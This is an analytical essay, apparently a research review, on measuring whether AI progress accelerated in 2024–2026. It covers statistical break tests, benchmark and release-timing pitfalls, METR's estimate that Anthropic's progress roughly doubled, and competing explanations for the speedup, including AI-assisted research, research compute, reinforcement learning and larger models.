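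Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data. A typical simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over a decade, with each model evaluated on a random quarter of the benchmarks. At a chosen date, capabilities began to improve twice as fast. The team estimated capability scores from the benchmark results and fitted a line with one break to the leading models' scores. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slope after the break to the slope before it passed a set threshold. With moderate noise, they detected the doubling within two to three months.

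That is much sooner than the year in the worked example, and the slope formula explains most of the difference. The simulation's scatter of 0.05 units is about a month of progress at the 0.55 units a year that the team measured, whereas the worked example's scatter of 0.7 in log efficiency is almost five months. The simulation also produces 60 models a year instead of eight. With the simulation's values, the formula puts a doubling at about three standard errors after three months.

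The formula also predicts that, if models appear at a steady rate, detection time grows with the noise σ as σ to the power 2/3, so detection should take four times as long with eight times as much noise. In the simulations, raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

However, the method detected a 4-fold acceleration only slightly faster than a 2-fold one, although the formula implies it should take about half the time. One likely explanation is that some detections were false positives. When Ho and colleagues simulated data without any acceleration, the method still detected one in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. They therefore recommend using it to flag periods for further investigation.

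On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep. That was just under the 2-fold threshold the team had set, so the spread of reasoning models didn't count as an acceleration.

A rule for safety policy has to keep false alarms rarer than that. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose one based on the requirement that a company's progress be at least five times as fast as its earlier trend for at least three months. They measure the recent rate from two models of the same company:

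rate = (score of new model − score of earlier model) / (years between them).

A slope calculated from only two models' scores is noisy. If each score has an error of 2 points and the models are three months apart, the rate has a standard error of about 11 points a year. The earlier trend in their example is 16 points a year, so noise could make an unchanged trend look twice as fast about one time in fourteen, but would almost never make it look five times as fast. However, the rule also misses a sustained doubling or tripling. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, scored 2.7 on it.

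### How a break test can go wrong

Choosing the break date after looking at the data makes a false alarm more likely. If an analyst tests one date picked in advance, noise alone passes the two-error test 5% of the time. With five independent dates, at least one passes 23% of the time. Nearby dates share most of their data, so testing 5,000 candidates gives noise far fewer chances to pass than 5,000 independent tests would, but still many. The Akaike criterion penalizes the break date as if it were one ordinary parameter, which is too small a penalty for a date chosen from so many candidates.

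The choice of where to place the break can also determine the size of the result. In the example in *Over eight months of progress in two*, moving the break by one model changed Anthropic's slope ratio for Mythos Preview from 1.86 to 4.28. The larger ratio depends on two models released two months apart. To check whether every new model had looked like a break when it was new, Anthropic refitted its index at each past release using only the data available then.

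An analyst who keeps updating the baseline can miss a large cumulative speedup. If progress gets 20% faster every year, its pace has doubled after four years, but each comparison with the year before shows only a 20% increase. Anterola and colleagues therefore fix the baseline to a set period, such as 2024.

A one-time jump can look like a change in the rate of progress. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed, a log gain of 0.69, and progress then continues at the old rate. If the analyst requires the two line segments to meet at the break, the second must be steeper to reach the higher points. With a well-established earlier trend, the jump makes the annual log gain look 1.0 higher after one year of data and 0.5 higher after two. Fitting separate, unconnected lines removes this error, and so does waiting for more data. A jump and a change in rate can also occur together. dprkay (2026),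 in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched it quite well.

The choice of curve matters most for predictions. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models capability as the product of two technologies, base models and reasoning, and gets a curve that resembles METR's time-horizon data. In that model, reasoning may soon level off, ending rapid growth unless there is another breakthrough. An exponential and a curve that is about to flatten can look alike for years, so a good fit to past data doesn't show that an acceleration will last.

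#### Problems with the measuring scale

Benchmarks become less informative as models approach a perfect score. On the S-shaped curve that links capability to scores, a one-point error in the percentage score causes 5 times as much error in estimated capability at 95% as at 50%, and 13 times as much at 98%. The scatter therefore increases for the newest models, which matter most. Wrong answer keys also cap the achievable score, which can make continuing progress look like a slowdown. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its index were below Mythos Preview's level, which left that model's score especially uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

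Adding harder benchmarks restores the signal, but Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them yet. If so, the first models to make progress on these benchmarks get too much credit until more results come in.

A scale can also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder than tasks that take them 2 minutes, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about 5 minutes, and December 2024, when o1's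 was about 39 minutes. Part of the growth in that period may have come from the unevenness of the scale, in which case the time-horizon data understate the acceleration that followed.

Errors that stay constant distort a trend much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length could change it, for instance if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that with the public data.

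#### Problems with which models appear, and when

Companies now release models more often, and this alone can look like faster progress. Records are partly due to luck, and more releases give more chances for a lucky result. Suppose all of a year's models are equally good and their measured efficiency has a scatter of 0.7. On average, the best of eight will score 1.0 above the true value, and the best of 16 will score 1.24 above it. Doubling the number of releases would therefore add 0.24, or about seven weeks of apparent progress, without any improvement in the models. A regression that treats each release as one point also gives more weight to busy periods. Epoch deals with this weighting by drawing a line between successive records and taking one value per day, but this doesn't remove the luck in the records.

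The company with the best model can also change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that the industry-wide break of 2024 was a speedup at OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024 but do show one in late 2025. An analyst who tracks only the best model from any company could mistake these two speedups, one at each company, for successive accelerations of a single process.

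Unreleased models create a gap between what companies can do and what outsiders measure. A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it shifts the trend line without changing its slope, but a changing delay alters the slope. If a company shortens the delay from six months to three over the course of a year, its releases cover 15 months of progress in 12, and the trend looks 25% steeper. A lengthening delay makes it look flatter. Anterola and colleagues note that a company could hold back a model to avoid crossing a threshold. They would rather date models by when they became available internally, and they suggest outside audits when a company delays a release.

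Even an internal date comes after the research that produced the model. A training method that an AI system discovers in January may enter a large training run in March, and the finished model may reach the public in August. The slope measured in August then reflects discoveries made months earlier. If AI's contribution doubled every six months, a six-month lag would make the true contribution twice what the data show.

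The lag also makes it easy to credit the wrong model. Anthropic notes that if AI helped to build Mythos Preview, the help came from earlier models. The research that Mythos Preview speeds up can affect only later models.

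## What measurements through 2026 show, and how much of the change is due to AI

The most detailed evidence of a change of pace in 2026 comes from Anthropic, which scores its models on its own capability index (AECI) and let METR see the scores of unreleased models.

### From April to August 2026

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier models, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near the line. Judging by METR's later figures, the index had been rising by about 15 points a year, so the 5.8-point gap equals roughly four and a half months of progress.

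A single score can easily be off by several points. In Epoch AI's public version of the index, the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134.3, with an uncertainty range of 129.9 to 138.7. Most of Anthropic's tests were also too easy for Mythos Preview. For both reasons, one model above the line was weak evidence that progress had sped up.

Anthropic didn't attribute the jump to AI research, and its system card put AI's effect well short of doubling the pace of progress.

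Outsiders had little to check such statements against. METR had the same difficulty with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the case also depended on internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which was public.

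By August, Anthropic's estimate had risen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that month's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

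### METR's assessment of November 2026

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team didn't test the unreleased models itself. It dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that changes in release delays wouldn't distort the results.

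METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in one year as it previously made in about two.

The interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

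Including models from all developers lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this result. METR suggested two possible reasons for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the company's acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would distort a comparison that uses everyone's scores. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

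Most of the METR team concluded from all its evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they said 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This claim is broader than METR's finding, which covered tasks with clear answers. METR was unsure how far the gains carried over to less defined work.

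The result depends heavily on models that Anthropic kept internal. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in the rate. The internal models continue the steeper line after that step, and including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. They are good evidence against a jump alone, but they don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change in slope, such as the 1.63-fold steepening in dprkay's version of the graph. When dprkay delayed the break by ten weeks to give Mythos Preview time to influence later research, the steepening was 1.69-fold.

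Nobody outside Anthropic can check METR's overall judgment, because the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would show most directly whether efficiency gains had accelerated.

### What the index implies about efficiency

AECI measures capability, which depends on training compute as well as on algorithmic efficiency. If the score rises in proportion to the log of effective compute, its slope is proportional to

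log growth of training compute + log growth of efficiency.

Suppose efficiency had been growing 6-fold a year and training compute 3.75-fold, the latter being the product of the growth in spending and in chips' compute per dollar estimated in *From AGI to ASI*. The natural logs of these rates are 1.79 and 1.32, which add up to 3.11. A 1.9-fold acceleration in capability would raise that sum to 5.92. If compute kept growing at the same rate, efficiency would have to supply the remaining 4.59, which is 2.6 times its earlier 1.79 and corresponds to 99-fold growth a year.

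| Ratio of new to old AECI slope | Yearly efficiency gain if training compute grows 3.75-fold a year throughout | Yearly efficiency gain if training compute is constant throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8-fold | 7-fold |
| 1.4 | 21-fold | 12-fold |
| 1.9 | 99-fold | 30-fold |
| 2.9 | 2,200-fold | 180-fold |

These figures don't measure Anthropic's efficiency. The 6-fold baseline is uncertain and describes the whole industry's most capable models, and a point on the index may not represent the same multiple of effective compute at every level. If growth in training compute slowed in 2026, the implied efficiency gain would be larger than in the table. Even a ratio of 1.4 implies that the yearly gain at least doubled, so a modest bend in the capability index can represent a large change in efficiency.

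The obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration is faster growth in training compute. After seeing Anthropic's records of training compute, METR said it was confident that this was not the cause, but Anthropic did not let it publish the details. Public information supports METR's conclusion. For compute alone to explain a ratio of 1.9 in the example, it would have had to grow about 62-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold. At that rate, a company whose largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP in October 2025 would have needed about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year later. In December, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This doesn't exclude one or two much larger runs, but it makes a general surge in training compute unlikely.

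### Why METR credits AI with most of the acceleration

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. The guess covers only the increase in the rate of progress. For example, if the rate doubled from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, which is 40% of the current rate. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.2. AI's share of current progress could be higher if AI also took over work that people used to do, because that replacement wouldn't appear in the acceleration.

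Little public evidence supports the 80% figure. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR lacked decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR thought factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, and attributed only the pace a year later mainly to AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much."

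In an interview, one researcher described a plausible mechanism to METR. The researcher said that staff once left some ideas untested because coding each one would have taken a day or more, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Other researchers gave different explanations. According to dprkay, two of the eleven quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favored a factor unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. Hiring at its earlier rate would maintain the old trend without steepening it, so headcount figures, which METR saw, could help test that explanation.

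AI was mostly helping people do research rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs of this. The 80% figure is therefore an estimate of how much AI improved people's work, which depends on the other resources they had.

### Did research compute cause part of it?

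METR's statement about training compute doesn't cover the chips researchers need to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once growth in this research compute is included.

The argument uses Greenblatt's rule that progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They then have more ideas to test, so an extra chip for experiments is more useful. If chip prices stay the same, Tadepalli expects the company to add research compute until it too has grown K-fold. Progress then rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. In log terms, AI directly supplied 55% of the increase and the extra compute supplied 45%. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, applies this split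 to METR's 80%, attributing 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, and leaving 20% for other causes.

Some of Anthropic's researchers described their work in a way that fits this. One told METR they were now limited only by ideas and compute, not by code. METR expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can add enough of it. But that is an inference from what the company had reason to do. Tadepalli has no figures for how much research compute Anthropic actually added or how fast it was growing before. The earlier trend already included ordinary growth in compute, so only faster growth could have steepened it.

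Tadepalli concedes that the weakest premise is the constant cost of extra compute. Anthropic has to buy more chips or divert them from training and customers, and each further chip probably costs more than the last. A rising cost would lead the company to add less research compute, so AI would get more of the credit. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI would get 80% of the combined credit only if the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute.

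We can use the same model to calculate the effect of smaller increases. Suppose the cost is proportional to compute raised to a power e, and the company expands research compute until the added benefit again equals the cost. AI's share of the combined effect is then (0.55 + e)/(1 + e). Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI's share of the whole acceleration.

| Cost of an extra chip after research compute doubles | AI's share of the combined effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
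|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15 times as high | 63% | 50% |
| 1.5 times as high | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times as high | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times as high | 81% | 64% |

The conclusion that AI's share is below half therefore fails if the cost rises by more than about 15% per doubling. Such an increase seems likely for a company that is short of chips. However, the table assumes Greenblatt's rule, in which extra labor can always make up for limited compute. If labor and compute are harder to substitute for each other, the company has a stronger reason to add compute alongside AI. Under that assumption, Tadepalli finds that AI's share of the combined effect stays below 75% even if the cost rises 4-fold per doubling.

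Anthropic could also have been slow to move chips to research. For AI to keep 80% of the combined credit, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this implausible because leading laboratories pay close attention to how they allocate compute. The argument is reasonable, but data on the allocation would be much better evidence. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which might have helped, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through.

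Part of the disagreement may be about whether to credit AI with the effect of extra chips. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity and the company responds by doubling its research compute, so progress doubles. AI alone would have made progress 1.46 times as fast, and the extra chips alone 1.37 times as fast. But if the company would never have added the chips without AI, none of the speedup would have happened without AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted the effect of extra chips as AI's for this reason. That approach would be reasonable for judging whether progress would have sped up without AI, but Tadepalli's figure better describes how much of the speedup a limit on research compute could prevent.

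### Does doubled progress require a 10-fold uplift?

Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, reasoned in the other direction. Cotra started from METR's finding that progress had doubled and estimated, in three steps, that AI must have raised researchers' productivity roughly 10-fold.

Cotra reasons that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so efficiency growth must have sped up by more than capability growth did, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra then widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it. The inference from capability to efficiency is sound, and the baseline used above gives 2.7 times, but these figures assume that the rate of capability growth doubled. If it had risen only 1.3-fold, which METR said wouldn't have surprised it, efficiency growth would have to be only about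 1.5 times as fast.

To estimate labor from efficiency gains, Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute contribute equally to progress. Progress then grows with the square root of labor, so a 2- to 3-fold speedup requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labor. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal contributions.

| Assumption about labor and research compute | Uplift needed for a 2-fold speedup | Uplift needed for a 3-fold speedup |
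|---|---|---|
| Cotra's equal weights | 4 | 9 |
| Greenblatt's weights, 0.55 and 0.45 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Equal weights, inputs harder to substitute (ρ = −0.4) | 5.2 | 22 |
| Research compute grows in proportion to the uplift, as Tadepalli argues | 2 | 3 |

If the inputs are even harder to substitute for each other, with ρ at −1 and equal weights, unlimited labor could at most double the speed. In that case, extra research compute must have contributed to the measured acceleration, unless METR's estimate is too high.

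Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that progresses twice as fast also uses up its easy ideas twice as fast, so it needs a growing uplift to keep the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate from a range of 4–9 to about 10, and says that a substantially higher or lower number is plausible.

As a rough example, suppose that before AI helped, the number of researchers grew 1.75-fold a year and research compute tripled each year, and that this growth was just enough to keep progress steady. With equal weights, the combined research input grew by √(1.75 × 3), or about 2.3-fold a year. Six months of efficiency growth at double speed uses up an extra half-year's worth of ideas, so the company needs 2.3^0.5, or about 1.5, times as much research input to make up for them. Because progress depends on the square root of labor, the uplift must be 1.5², or about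 2.3, times as large, which raises it from 4 to about 9. Six months at triple speed would use up an extra year's worth of ideas and raise the required uplift from 9 to about 47.

The result of about 10 therefore comes from combining the low end of Cotra's range with a moderate allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Other reasonable assumptions give results from 2 to nearly 50. The assumption about research compute matters most at the low end, because under Tadepalli's version a large uplift would not be needed at the start.

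Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff independently estimated an uplift of about 12-fold in informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji reactions. METR gave this estimate little weight. In Kwa's (2026) model, the 45-fold growth in Anthropic's code per engineer implies an uplift of 3.7 to 12, depending on how easily code replaces other work, though the uplift could easily be lower if some of the added code has little value. Both pieces of evidence are consistent with a 10-fold uplift, but neither is accurate enough to rule out a 3-fold one.

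### Explanations that don't involve AI research

#### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train heavily with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's trend accelerated only in late 2025, but nostalgebraist observes that the two changes look alike. Both slopes roughly doubled, and both trends were fairly straight before and after the change. Anthropic may therefore have begun training reasoning models at large scale about a year after OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents available in 2024 weren't good enough.

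This is the strongest alternative explanation because it explains the timing and size of the change, and its proposed cause had already produced the same effect elsewhere. It also fits METR's view that other factors played a part in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgment about October 2026, but the evidence for that judgment is mostly redacted. METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule it out, because Anthropic could have used better reinforcement learning methods, or moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without increasing the growth rate of its total training compute.

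More data could separate the two explanations. The gains from scaling up reinforcement learning should fade once its share of a company's training compute can't grow further, a limit dprkay thinks may be close. Gains from AI-assisted research should continue and probably grow. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, so a second break in OpenAI's trend would be evidence that AI is the cause.

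#### Larger models

Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger tier of Claude models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested it might be about five times larger than its predecessors, and doubted that AI research was accelerating itself. If its training also took five times the compute, the extra effective compute would add about 8 points to the index, based on the baseline above. That is more than the 5.8-point jump, although the earlier trend already included some growth in compute.

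Size can therefore explain April's result without any change in research speed, but it can't easily explain the later models. In dprkay's versions of METR's graph, the scores of the smaller Opus models rose by about 35 points a year after Mythos Preview, compared with 27 to 29 points a year for the Mythos line. dprkay attributes some of this to distillation from Mythos, which would produce such gains only until the Opus models caught up. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double the old rate only recently.

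METR said that faster scaling of training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But compute may have grown at its usual average rate in uneven steps, with a large one at Mythos Preview after smaller ones for the Opus models. The long-run trend would be the same, but a line fitted to the months around the large step would be too steep.

#### Benchmarks and the choice of baseline

EconoTimes reports that METR said its estimate could be too high because of overfitting, in which a company raises its scores by training on material that resembles the tests, or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the index is now rising 29 points a year, the ratio is 1.9 with an earlier rate of 15 points a year, but less than 1.5 with an earlier rate of 20.

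Overfitting to benchmarks can explain an acceleration only if the overfitting increased. If a company had always tuned its models to benchmarks to the same extent, its scores would be too high but their slope would be correct. The suggestion that Anthropic tunes its models less than its competitors do is also about the amount of tuning, and is little evidence of whether tuning increased. METR could check internal measures that don't depend on public benchmarks, so its overall judgment is less vulnerable to overfitting than the AECI result alone.

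### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets its acceleration threshold at double the earlier rate of progress. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version defines this earlier rate as the fastest the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

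In its November review of the August risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though they might already have crossed the threshold. The published numbers don't quite establish Cotra's stronger conclusion that Anthropic had crossed it, because the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained earlier rate of progress, whereas the baseline for METR's 1.9 is a period that may have been slow. If Tadepalli is right, the condition about cause is also unclear, because a company could count research compute added in response to AI either as part of AI's effect or as another input.

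On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The statement adds a forecast from the company, which has better information than anyone outside it, but no new measurement of how much AI had already contributed.

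### Can the acceleration be traced to any named optimization?

No published evidence connects the acceleration to any particular AI-made kernel, algorithm or training method. AlphaEvolve's measured savings were at Google, so they can't have raised the scores of Anthropic's models.

A similar saving at Anthropic would be too small to see in AECI. With the earlier slope of 15 points a year and the growth rates used above, a 1% saving in training compute adds about 0.05 points, or 0.08 if training compute wasn't growing. Two versions of what dprkay takes to be the same pretrained model differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, at least 19 times as much.

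Faster kernels are also unlikely to be a direct cause, because they help a final model by increasing its training compute. If METR counted operations, it has already excluded faster growth in training compute. Kernels could still have contributed by letting Anthropic run more experiments on its research chips.

The acceleration is much larger than the total from any list of published savings. If progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI added about 2.5 to annual log growth, equal to about 250 separate savings of 1% each year. If progress sped up 1.3-fold and AI's share of the increase was Tadepalli's 44%, AI added about 0.41, equal to about 41 such savings. Researchers METR interviewed described a broader effect, and one said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. If that is how AI sped up Anthropic's progress, many of the improvements would be credited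 to human researchers, and an inventory of AI discoveries would leave them out.
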